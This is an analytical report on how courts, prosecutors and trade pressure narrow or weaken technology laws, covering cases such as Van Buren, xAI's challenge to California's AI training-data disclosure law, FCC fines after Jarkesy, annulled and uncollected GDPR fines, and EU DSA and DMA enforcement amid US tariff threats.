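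The two men behind the London attack each received a much heavier sentence of five and a half years. *‘Selfish Bravado’ Behind TfL Cyber-Attack, Judge Says as Pair Jailed* (Poireault, 2026) reports the judge's view of their motive. Their sentences were well below the Section 3ZA maximum of 14 years, or life in the gravest cases, even though the attack disrupted millions of people's lives. In the United States, federal guidelines recommend longer sentences as the financial loss rises, but judges can depart from them. Urban's judge in effect did so by imposing two years more than prosecutors had requested.

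It is hard to say how consistent British judges are. Porcedda, in *Sentencing Data Crime*, describes the documentation of British cybercrime as haphazard and could analyse only 17 sets of sentencing remarks. One practitioner blamed the judges, arguing in SCL's *The 30-year-old Computer Misuse Act is not fit for purpose* that even those at Southwark, a London court that specialises in fraud, did not understand computer crime well enough. The high conviction rate gives this opinion little support.

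### Is restraint the right answer to a broad offence?

Some people think prosecutors should bring few cases because the offence is too broad. The British Act makes unauthorised access a crime whatever the motive. A researcher who tests a hospital's website for security flaws and reports one may have committed the same offence as a thief. On this view, full enforcement would make computers less safe, and a prosecutor who declines such a case is correcting a drafting mistake.

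The US Justice Department made this restraint official in May 2022. Its policy tells federal prosecutors to decline CFAA charges if the evidence shows that someone was doing good-faith security research. This means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet is not protected. The policy also rules out charges for merely breaking a website's terms of service, for example by exaggerating on a dating profile. Prosecutors have to consult the department's computer crime section before they charge anyone under the CFAA.

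The policy dilutes the CFAA without changing its text. The protection it offers is fragile because a later administration can withdraw it, a defendant cannot enforce it in court, and it does not stop state prosecutors or companies that sue under the CFAA's private right of action. A statutory defence would be more secure. According to Computer Weekly, a British minister has said the government is considering one for researchers who meet certain safeguards. In February 2026 the opposition proposed a clause that would have required the government to review the need for such a defence within a year (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026).

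However, restraint by police and prosecutors explains very few of the cases in England and Wales that end without a conviction. Of the 4,667 offences that police closed in the year to March 2025, they or prosecutors dropped 37 because further action was not in the public interest, and dealt with another 29 through education or similar measures. Those 66 offences were 1.4 percent of the total, while 76 percent had no suspect. A legal defence for researchers would therefore prevent almost no convictions. Its benefits would not appear in crime statistics either, because a researcher who fears prosecution may never look for the flaw.

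## How do courts narrow technology laws and cut fines?

In cases against large companies, judges often make the final decision about what a technology law achieves, because the regulator knows whom to accuse and the company can afford years of litigation. Most hacking cases never reach a judge, because police don't find a suspect.

Courts can reduce the force of a law in three ways. They can read a duty narrowly, making lawful some conduct that prosecutors or regulators had treated as illegal. They can block a statute, or an agency's power to enforce it, usually because it conflicts with a constitution. They can also annul or reduce a penalty and leave the duty as it was. A legislature can reverse a narrow reading by changing a few words of the statute, and a regulator can often impose an annulled penalty again with better reasons. A constitutional ruling is harder to undo because it binds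 the legislature too, so lawmakers have to find another way to reach their goal.

### Van Buren and the misuse of a valid login

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid login for a licence plate database. An acquaintance secretly working with the FBI offered him about $5,000 to look up a plate, and he did so, breaking his department's rules. Prosecutors charged him under the CFAA, the main US computer crime law, and a jury convicted him. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in June 2021 by six votes to three (SCOTUSblog, *Van Buren v. United States*).

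The CFAA punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or "exceed authorized access". Van Buren was allowed to use the database, so his case depended on the meaning of "exceeds authorized access". The Heritage Foundation's *High Court Got It Right in Van Buren v. U.S* quotes the definition, which covers someone who uses authorised access to obtain information that "the accesser is not entitled so to obtain".

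The two sides disagreed about the word "so". Van Buren argued that it referred to the method just mentioned, using a computer that one is allowed to use. On that reading, he was entitled to the plate records because he could get them that way. The government argued that "so" also covered the circumstances, including the purpose, which would entitle him to the records for police work but not for a bribe.

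Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, sided with Van Buren. SCOTUSblog describes the test as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a given part of the system. For example, a hospital clerk who can open billing files but not medical records does not commit this offence by looking up a neighbour's address in the billing files out of curiosity, but she does if she finds a way into the medical records. Barrett thought this treated the statute's two phrases consistently, since both then depend on whether someone may enter, not why.

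The majority also worried that the government's reading would make a lot of ordinary behaviour criminal. Employers often allow work computers to be used only for business, so under that reading, Barrett pointed out, an employee who read the news on one would have violated the CFAA (Reason, 2021). ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* gives another of her examples, using a false name on Facebook.

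Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito. Thomas argued that a right to use something usually depends on the purpose. A parking valet, for example, may drive a customer's car to a parking space but may not take it for a joyride. In Thomas's view, Van Buren likewise had no right to take license plate records from a police database for money.

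After the ruling, this part of the CFAA no longer covers a large group of insiders. Police officers, bank clerks and company employees who misuse a valid login do not "exceed authorized access", whatever their motives, and neither do people who merely break a website's terms of service. Other laws, such as those on bribery and trade secrets, still cover some of this conduct, but a federal hacking charge no longer protects a person whose records an officer looks up out of malice.

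The Supreme Court diluted the statute in only part of the country and confirmed existing practice in the rest, because federal appeals courts had disagreed for years about how to read it. The courts covering California and New York already used the narrow reading, while the one covering Georgia and Florida used the broad one.

The majority also left open whether a gate has to be technical, such as a password, or whether a written rule is enough. An employer that tells staff to stay out of the payroll folder but leaves it unlocked cannot be sure that the CFAA protects the folder. The safe course is to restrict access in the software, which also makes the data more secure.

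### California's platform transparency law

In the United States, companies can challenge disclosure duties on a constitutional ground that rarely applies to other duties, even though disclosure duties leave them free to run their business as they like. The First Amendment protects people and companies from being made to speak, and a duty to publish something can count as compelled speech.

In 2022, California passed AB 587, which applied to social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. They had to publish their terms of service and report to the state attorney general twice a year. Each report had to state whether and how the company defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and how many posts it had flagged and removed in each category. Penalties could reach $15,000 per violation per day.

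X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued in 2023. The district judge refused to block the law, treating the reports as factual information about a commercial service. Courts review requirements to disclose such information under a relaxed test from a 1985 case on lawyers' advertisements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed. It held that the reports went beyond describing a product, because a company would have to reveal its opinion on contested questions such as what counts as hate speech.

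The appeals court therefore applied strict scrutiny, under which a law survives only if it serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. The court found that AB 587 probably failed that test. The judges suggested that California could have asked companies whether they moderate certain categories of speech without making them define those categories in public.

The case settled in February 2025. California agreed that the disputed parts of the law violated the First Amendment, promised not to enforce them, and paid about $345,000 of X's legal costs. Platforms still have to publish their terms of service and file them with the state, but this duty is much less useful because most large platforms already published their terms. The reports California gave up would have let outsiders compare how companies apply those terms. Producing such reports is feasible, since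 the same companies have to publish moderation figures in Europe under the Digital Services Act.

### xAI's challenge to training-data disclosure

A second California law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and is now before the same appeals court. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. The law applies to systems released since 2022.

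xAI sued three days before the law took effect and published a short summary the next day. It argues that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague to follow. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes how Judge Jesus Bernal dealt with each argument in March 2026, when he refused to suspend the law while the case continues.

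- **Trade secrets.** xAI had argued mostly in hypotheticals. It had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned data in a distinctive way, so the judge could not tell whether it had a secret to lose.
- **Vagueness.** xAI complained that the law does not define "dataset", but used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.
- **Compelled speech.** The judge thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers choose between products. He applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to advance a substantial public interest without restricting more speech than necessary. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but it needed to show that it was likely to win.

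Better evidence could strengthen the trade-secret argument. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property, and that an owner's claim depends on whether it could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. For example, a company that trained a model in 2022 had no warning of a law passed in 2024.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November. The duty remains in force, and the district court has paused its own proceedings until the appeal ends.

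The legal test the court chooses matters more than whether this one statute survives. xAI wants strict scrutiny. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page on its brief supporting California's law, argues for a relaxed test for laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten the disclosure duties in state laws on frontier AI. Campaigners quoted there think such a ruling is unlikely but would do great damage.

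The judges could also block only part of the law. In a case on California's climate disclosure rules, the Ninth Circuit let the state require reports on emissions from companies' own operations and purchased energy. It temporarily blocked required reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A similar ruling on AB 2013 might keep required disclosures such as collection dates and drop those closest to trade secrets.

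Even if AB 2013 survives intact, it may produce little disclosure. It requires only a "high-level summary" and sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it by suing under its general unfair competition law. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material and partnerships. Companies can comply with little effort if nobody has established how much detail the law requires, and the paused lawsuit delays an answer.

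### Can US agencies fine companies without a jury?

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in the kinds of civil cases that courts of law traditionally heard. For decades, many federal agencies imposed fines through their own officials, with limited court review. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission from doing this in fraud cases. The agency had fined hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm $300,000 after a hearing before one of its own judges. The Court held that a fine meant to punish is a traditional legal remedy and that securities fraud closely resembles an old common-law claim, so Jarkesy was entitled to a jury.

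Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the reasoning might endanger more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose fines. Telecom companies soon tested that reasoning. They had sold access to customers' location data to intermediaries, which passed it on to other businesses, and news reports in 2018 revealed abuses. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined T-Mobile about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million for failing to protect the data.

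The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that a company fined by the FCC can either pay and appeal or refuse to pay. If it appeals, judges review the order without a jury and largely defer to the agency on the facts. If it refuses to pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue and must prove the case to a jury from the beginning. AT&T and other telecom companies paid and appealed, arguing that the FCC had denied them a jury. One appeals court agreed with AT&T, while two others rejected the same argument from the other companies.

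In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC, reasoning that an FCC fine does not bind anyone. The agency cannot seize the money, unpaid fines accrue no interest, and the agency may not hold an unpaid fine against a company in other proceedings. The order's only legal effect is to allow the Justice Department to sue, and a jury in that suit would have to ignore the FCC's findings.

The National Law Review argues that the FCC kept its power only because it "isn't really much of a power at all." This seems right about the law, though companies may still have practical reasons to pay. The effect on the expected penalty can be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Justice Department sues over half of all unpaid fines and wins 60 percent of those cases. A $57 million fine is then worth

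$57 million × 0.5 × 0.6 = $17.1 million.

Companies that once paid because they believed payment was mandatory now know they can wait. The Congressional Research Service says more of them may wait, but notes that a trial is expensive and that defying a regulator can harm a company's reputation. The Justice Department also gains influence, because it can decline to sue over a violation the FCC has found. At least eleven other federal statutes use a similar procedure.

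AT&T and Verizon did not benefit from this themselves. They argued that the FCC's orders had misled them into paying and that they should be refunded. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) reports that the majority declined to address this argument. Justice Thomas, the only dissenter, agreed with the majority about juries but would have refunded the payments.

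Both rulings left in place the rules on what companies must do with location data and what they must tell investors. After *Jarkesy*, the SEC must sue in court to get a fine for fraud, rather than use its simpler in-house proceedings. The FCC ruling gives Congress a model for fines that survive constitutional review, but under that model any contested case could go to a jury trial.

### Amazon's €746 million fine

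European regulators have to justify their fines in court. In July 2021 Luxembourg's data protection regulator fined Amazon €746 million over targeted advertising, then the largest fine under the GDPR. Amazon had used people's data for these ads without asking for consent. It relied on "legitimate interests", a provision that allows some uses of data if they are necessary and do not override people's rights. A lower court upheld the decision in March 2025, but Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled it on 12 March 2026.

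The judges agreed with the regulator on most of Amazon's violations. They confirmed that Amazon had no valid legal basis for the advertising, had informed people poorly, and had not properly respected their rights to see, correct and delete their data (PPC Land, 2026). The fine fell because the regulator had skipped two steps.

The more important of these was an assessment of fault. The GDPR requires regulators to consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when deciding on a fine. Luxembourg's regulator had treated this as one factor among many in setting the amount. In December 2023, more than two years after the Amazon decision, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Deutsche Wohnen* that regulators can impose a fine only if the breach was intentional or negligent.

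The Berlin regulator fined Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company, about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. German courts sought a ruling from the Court of Justice, which held that a regulator can fine a company without first identifying the person in it who committed the breach. This makes it much easier to fine large organisations, where responsibility is often spread across departments. But the court also held that a breach alone is not enough for a fine, because the company must have acted at least negligently.

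Negligence in this sense is usually not hard to prove. A company is negligent if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it knew, and no manager needs to have known about the breach. But the regulator has to examine whether the company was negligent, and Luxembourg's had not. It had even accepted that Amazon acted without intent and had analysed its duties in good faith. The Administrative Court applied *Deutsche Wohnen* to the regulator's earlier decision because the Court of Justice's rulings establish what EU law has meant from the start.

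Luxembourg's regulator had also called fines "the rule" and failed to consider alternatives. In 2024 the Court of Justice had held that a regulator does not have to fine every breach and must choose a measure that is appropriate, necessary and proportionate. On a smaller point, the judges set aside the regulator's finding on the right to object to data use, because it had raised that accusation only in its final decision, when Amazon could no longer answer it.

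The regulator, the CNPD, replied that its main work had succeeded, since the judges had confirmed its key findings and Amazon had complied with its order before the hearing in January 2026. Amazon now asks users for consent. This is a fair defence of the decision's purpose, but it does not show that the decision caused the change. In 2023 the Court of Justice also ruled against Meta's use of legitimate interests for personalised advertising, and the Digital Markets Act began to require the largest platforms to get consent for much of their combining of data. Amazon also benefited from its old practice for part of the dispute, and in December 2021 a court suspended the order to change it.

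The case is back with the regulator, which can impose a new fine if it finds negligence and explains why a fine is the right measure. It must judge Amazon by the law and practice of the period from April 2019, when the investigation began. That may be difficult because the Court of Justice had not yet ruled on legitimate interests in online advertising.

A French case ended more quickly. In December 2025 France's highest administrative court cut a separate €32 million fine against Amazon's French warehouse business to €15 million, setting the new amount itself. The judges in Luxembourg thought they could not assess fault for the first time on appeal, because Amazon would then lose one level of review. The Luxembourg approach protects the company better, but it forced the regulator to start again on the penalty nearly seven years after the investigation began.

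### Why Ireland has collected so little

Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed €4.04 billion in fines by January 2026 and collected about €20 million, or roughly 0.5 percent. The Irish Times obtained the yearly figures under freedom of information law and reported them in *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026).

| Year of the fine | Imposed | Collected | Share collected |
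|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 | 9.6% |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | Just over €1 billion | €17 million | About 1.7% |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 | 0.05% |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 | 0.09% |
| 2025 | More than €530 million | €125,000 | 0.02% |

The cause lies more in Irish law than in the regulator's conduct. A company has 28 days to appeal, and an appeal automatically suspends the duty to pay. Even if the company does not appeal, the regulator must ask a court to confirm the fine before collecting it. An order to change a practice, however, stays in force during an appeal unless a judge suspends it, according to *High Court*, Irish Legal News' report on TikTok.

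There is good reason to wait for a court to review a fine before collecting it, because the regulator investigates, decides and sets the penalty, and the appeal is the company's first chance to put its case to an independent judge. A company that won its appeal might also have trouble getting its money back if the state had already spent it.

But courts can review a fine fairly without letting the company keep the money in the meantime. Companies that appeal the European Commission's competition fines must pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. Under the Irish rule, appealing a large fine is worthwhile even with a weak case, because a fine without interest costs a company less the later it pays.

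The 0.5 percent figure nevertheless exaggerates the loss. The regulator told the newspaper that it considered none of the fines uncollectable. If courts uphold most of them, companies will have gained from the delay but will still have to pay billions. The figure reflects how slowly Irish courts handle appeals, and much of the money will be lost only if judges annul many of the fines.

Companies continue to appeal. In November 2026 Google went to court over a €403 million fine for its handling of location data (*Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, The Irish Times, 2026). A week later, The Irish Times reported that Tinder was challenging a decision, barely a month old, to fine it €11 million (*Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court*, 2026).

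### The WhatsApp and TikTok appeals

Ireland's Data Protection Commission said many of its unpaid fines depended on a case brought by WhatsApp. It had fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021 for telling users too little about how it used their data, after the European Data Protection Board ordered it to raise the proposed fine. WhatsApp appealed against the Irish decision in Ireland and challenged the Board's decision in the EU courts.

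In December 2022 the EU's General Court refused to hear WhatsApp's challenge to the Board's decision, reasoning that it was only a step towards the Irish regulator's decision, which WhatsApp could contest in a national court. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in February 2026. It held that WhatsApp could sue the Board directly, because the Board's decision bound the Irish regulator and left it no choice on the disputed points. It sent the case back to the General Court to consider the merits of WhatsApp's objections.

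More than four years after the fine, the Court of Justice had therefore decided only who could sue and where, not whether WhatsApp had broken the law or whether the fine was too high. The ruling is fair, since the body that makes a decision should have to defend it. But it also gives companies two sets of proceedings to pursue whenever the Board has intervened, as it did in several of the largest cases against Meta. An Irish judge may prefer to wait for the EU courts, and the fine stays unpaid in the meantime.

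In May 2025 Ireland fined TikTok €530 million, of which €485 million was for failing to ensure that European users' data was protected when staff in China accessed it and €45 million was for not telling users about the transfers. It also ordered TikTok to stop the transfers within six months unless it could make them lawful. TikTok appealed and said that complying would cost billions, and a judge suspended the order during the appeal, according to PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal*.

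The High Court ruled on the appeal in June 2026. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains that the judge upheld both findings of breach and rejected most of TikTok's 11 grounds of appeal. TikTok had argued that a company only needs to satisfy itself that data will be safe abroad. The judge held that the company must carry out an adequate assessment and be able to demonstrate the result. A regulator that finds a gap in the assessment can treat the gap as a breach without studying Chinese law itself.

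This part of the judgment makes the duty easier to enforce, because a regulator with few specialists in foreign law can now test a company's reasoning without having to prove what Chinese officials could do with the data.

TikTok did win on the remedy. The regulator had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law. It had also rejected, without giving reasons, TikTok's argument that its new privacy measures justified a milder order. The judge found that these errors did not affect the findings of breach but might have affected the orders, and told the regulator to reconsider the orders.

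The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* reports that the court left the €530 million fine standing. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports more precisely that the court confirmed the regulator was entitled to impose fines but left the amount for a further judgment. The court sent the ban on transfers back to the regulator, and the ban probably matters more to TikTok than the fine.

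### Which rulings weakened a duty?

To tell whether a judgment weakened a law, it helps to ask whether the authority could have won on the same facts with a better-prepared decision. Luxembourg's regulator might well have kept at least part of its fine if it had examined negligence and considered alternatives. The Irish regulator could easily have read the third expert opinion and explained its view of TikTok's privacy measures. Those judgments required the regulators to give better reasons, and they left the legal duties intact or even strengthened them.

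Better preparation would not have saved Van Buren's conviction or California's reports on hate speech. Both rulings count as dilution because they reduced what the law demands, though both can reasonably be defended. The broad reading of the CFAA could have made millions of office workers criminals. California's case is harder to judge, because the state had a real interest in how platforms moderate speech, and a narrower law might have served that interest without requiring companies to define contested terms.

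The jury cases left companies' duties unchanged and weren't about the FCC's reasons, but they made an agency's finding a weaker threat. Whether this dilutes the law in practice depends on how often companies refuse to pay and how often the Justice Department sues.

The fault requirement also weakens enforcement more than its low threshold suggests. A large company can seldom claim that it could not have known about a settled rule, but it can claim this much more easily about a new technology, where regulators and courts have not yet decided what the law requires. The first company to test an unclear rule may therefore receive an order to stop but no fine, and keep whatever it earned in the meantime. Supporters would answer that punishing a company for guessing wrong about an open question is unfair and might discourage useful products.

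Writing better reasons also takes staff time, and European regulators already imposed fines in only about 1.3 percent of their cases. If they respond to these judgments by writing longer decisions with the same staff, they will finish fewer cases. The extra time should shrink as the steps become routine. Courts also do not always rule for companies. Litigation over biometric privacy in Illinois made that state's law far more expensive to break.

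Fines imposed since *Deutsche Wohnen*, in which the Court of Justice made fault a condition for fines, will show whether regulators have adapted. Ireland's regulator fined Google and Tinder in 2026, long after that ruling. If judges annul those fines because the regulator did not examine negligence, it will not be able to argue that the requirement was introduced after it imposed them.

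## How does political and trade pressure affect the enforcement of platform laws?

A foreign government can use threats and private talks to press a regulator to hold back. Its influence is harder to trace than that of a court, which publishes its reasons when it weakens a technology law. Since early 2025 the US government has repeatedly threatened the EU with tariffs over its rules for online platforms. The European Commission, which enforces those rules against the largest companies, has kept opening cases and imposing fines, but the pressure could still have affected which companies it pursued, how long the cases took or the size of the fines.

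### The two EU laws

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content and other harms on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). Every year these services must assess the "systemic risks" they create, such as the sale of dangerous goods or harm to children, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also keep a public archive of their advertisements and give researchers access to data. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains that only the European Commission can enforce the systemic-risk duties, and that it can impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

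The Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers competition and applies to "gatekeepers", a few very large companies, including Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta, whose platforms other businesses need to reach customers. Since March 2024 they have had to follow conduct rules. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services above those of rivals and must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The Commission does not have to prove that a breach harmed competition. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or 20 percent for repeat offences.

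### The record to December 2026

The table compares six fines under the two laws.

| Company and law | Case opened | Preliminary findings | Fine | Approximate share of legal maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, DMA | March 2024 | June 2024 | €500 million, 23 April 2025 | 1.5% |
| Meta, DMA | March 2024 | July 2024 | €200 million, 23 April 2025 | 1.4% |
| X, DSA | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million, 5 December 2025 | 85% |
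| Temu, DSA | October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million, 28 May 2026 | 6–7% |
| AliExpress, DSA | March 2024 | June 2025 | €550 million, 20 July 2026 | 7% |
| Google, DMA | March 2024 | March 2025 | €890 million, 23 July 2026 | 2.5% |

The last column divides each fine by the maximum for a company with that revenue. Apple's revenue in its 2024 financial year was $391 billion, so the most it could have paid was

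$391 billion × 0.10 = $39.1 billion,

and the actual fine was about $570 million. The figures for Temu and AliExpress are rougher and assume that the revenue of their Chinese parent companies counts. X publishes no accounts, and its figure rests on press reports that it earned about $2.7 billion in 2024. If the revenue of Elon Musk's other companies counted too, the share would be far smaller.

Apple, Meta and X have all challenged their fines in the EU's General Court. The court has so far supported the Commission on which companies must follow the strictest rules. In 2025 it rejected challenges by Amazon and the German retailer Zalando to their classification as very large platforms under the DSA.

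Other DSA cases have run for years without a fine. The European Commission's list of its actions shows that it opened its first case against TikTok in February 2024 and had issued five sets of preliminary findings by November 2026. In the latest, the Commission told TikTok to change its video feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026)). Meta has faced DSA proceedings since April 2024. The Commission issued preliminary findings against it in October 2025, in April and July 2026, and on 3 December 2026.

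### Commitments instead of fines

A platform can offer commitments to end part of a case under the EU's Digital Services Act. If the European Commission accepts them, they become binding, and the Commission closes that part of the case without deciding whether the company broke the law. The Commission can fine the company if it later breaks its commitments.

Settling a case can be quick. In April 2024 the European Commission opened a case about a TikTok feature that rewarded people for watching videos. The case ended in August, when TikTok agreed to withdraw the feature from the EU permanently (Cullen International, 2024). On the day the Commission fined X, partly for a deficient advertising archive, it accepted TikTok's commitments to improve its own archive. AliExpress settled some issues in June 2025. It received preliminary findings on another issue the same day and a fine a year later.

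In November 2026 the European Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* that Facebook and Instagram users would get more accessible ways to report posts and complain about moderation. Germany had fined Facebook under the NetzDG in 2019 over a hidden reporting form.

Commitments, like GDPR settlements, may help users sooner than a contested fine would, but they do not produce a finding of a breach. They also do not establish what the law requires of other platforms.

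Action plans are different because they follow a finding of a breach. X's plan won approval in July 2026 and Temu's in October. Temu promised a risk analysis based on its own platform, with "reliable metrics" to test whether its measures work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment. If the metrics are sound, they will give the Commission evidence it would otherwise have to collect itself.

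### Proving that a platform managed a risk badly

The DSA does not require a platform to be free of scams or illegal goods, so harm alone does not prove a breach. A platform that showed its users two million scam advertisements may have blocked 38 million others, or 95 percent of the total. The Commission has to show that the platform misjudged the risk or failed to take a reasonable and effective measure against it, and much of the evidence is on the company's servers.

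The Commission has compared companies' written risk assessments with what outsiders can observe. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, describes two examples. Temu relied on general information about online shopping and did not examine whether its own recommendations promoted illegal products. Meta did not properly consider outside evidence of how many children under 13 use Facebook and Instagram. Sarah K wrote for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for strict enforcement, and sees these cases as a sign that risk assessments are becoming a real check on platforms. The Temu fine supports this view, but the findings against Meta are preliminary.

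In its latest Meta case, the European Commission uses the company's reports in another way. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta identified the risk of scam advertisements, yet the risk stayed largely unchanged through its first four annual assessments. The Commission also lists measures Meta could have taken, such as verifying advertisers and exchanging warnings with banks. The argument is easier to prove because Meta cannot easily claim it did not know about a problem it reported four years in a row. Meta can still reply that scammers adapted or that the measures would not have worked.

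Transparency duties are simpler to enforce than risk-assessment duties. X was fined over its advertising archive, researchers' access to data, and a blue checkmark that misled users because anyone could buy it. An official can check most of this from outside the company. The first fine for a poor risk assessment, against Temu, came nearly three years after the DSA's duties began for the first large platforms.

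Staffing may also slow these cases. De Gregorio and Demková (2025) warn in *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook* that giving the Commission sole responsibility for the largest platforms raises doubts about its capacity. Its workload has grown since then. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to its list, which covered 28 services in November.

### What the United States has done

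In February 2025 a White House memorandum ordered a review of foreign rules that burden American technology companies. The accompanying fact sheet named the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act (Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025)). After the EU fined Apple and Meta that April, the White House called the fines economic extortion.

The US and the EU reached a trade deal in July 2025 that capped US tariffs on most EU goods at 15 percent, but they soon disagreed about what it meant for technology companies. Days after the X fine, Bloomberg Government's *Greer 'Disappointed' in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025) quoted US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying that the deal included a promise not to discriminate against American digital companies. The Commission has maintained that its digital laws were never part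 of the deal.

Greer's office then threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. It named several possible targets, including the software company SAP and the AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen the DSA. The other four, including Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, ran organisations that study or fight online abuse.

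The visa bans may affect enforcement even if they never influence a commissioner. The Commission tests platforms' risk assessments against outside evidence, some of it from groups like Ahmed's. A researcher who needs to travel to the United States now has a reason to avoid the subject.

The most direct confrontation came in July 2026. On 21 July, US lawmakers urged President Trump to investigate the two laws under Section 301 of US trade law, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices (Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million "despite Washington preparing a fresh set of trade tariffs" (Euronews (2026), in *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*). Trump announced an investigation the next day. 冯 (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, reports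 that Trump complained of a fine without any explanation, although the Commission had published its reasons, and said he expected heavy tariffs soon.

The Commission replied that it welcomed talks but would preserve its regulatory "autonomy" (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026, *US launches trade probe into EU over big tech fines*).

The United States did later impose tariffs on EU goods, but officially for reasons other than platform laws. The duties that took effect on 24 July concerned forced labour. In November, the US Trade Representative's office published Section 301 findings on excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies (USTR, 2026) and proposed a 15 percent tariff on EU goods (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). The EU gains less from lenient enforcement against platforms the more often the United States imposes tariffs on other grounds.

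### Has pressure changed the choice of cases?

The Commission has shown little sign of avoiding American companies. In 2026 it opened DSA proceedings against four services, three of which (X, Snapchat and Booking.com) have American owners. The case against X concerned sexualised images made by its chatbot, Grok, and began a month after the visa bans. In November 2025 the Commission also opened a DMA investigation into how Google ranks news publishers, and began examining whether the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft should count as gatekeepers.

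By November 2026, all four large platforms with Chinese roots (AliExpress, Shein, Temu and TikTok) had faced DSA proceedings, while none of Google's five designated services had. This might suggest that the Commission was wary of US pressure, but it had not opened a DSA case against Google before Trump returned to office either. Google was also already facing DMA and antitrust cases, and illegal goods on Chinese marketplaces are easy to document with test purchases.

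Even some supporters of US pressure think it has not worked. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that opposes the DMA, wrote that the EU's general approach to American companies "has not changed". ITIF was arguing for a tougher response, so it had reason to describe the earlier efforts as a failure. The Commission's list of cases also would not show any case it decided not to open for fear of tariffs.

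Politics inside the EU can also affect enforcement. In *The Decentralisation of EU Digital Regulation*, Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello studied how all 27 member states apply four digital laws, including the DSA and DMA. They conclude that governments adjust their enforcement to domestic political priorities.

### Has it delayed decisions?

The evidence is strongest for political and trade pressure. In September 2025 the European Commission was about to fine Google over its advertising technology, under general antitrust law. Reuters and the news service MLex reported that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected because the EU was waiting for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine four days late, and Trump responded by threatening a Section 301 investigation (The Washington Times, 2025). The accounts of the delay rely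 on unnamed officials, but they include a date, a person and a reason, and the delay itself is on record.

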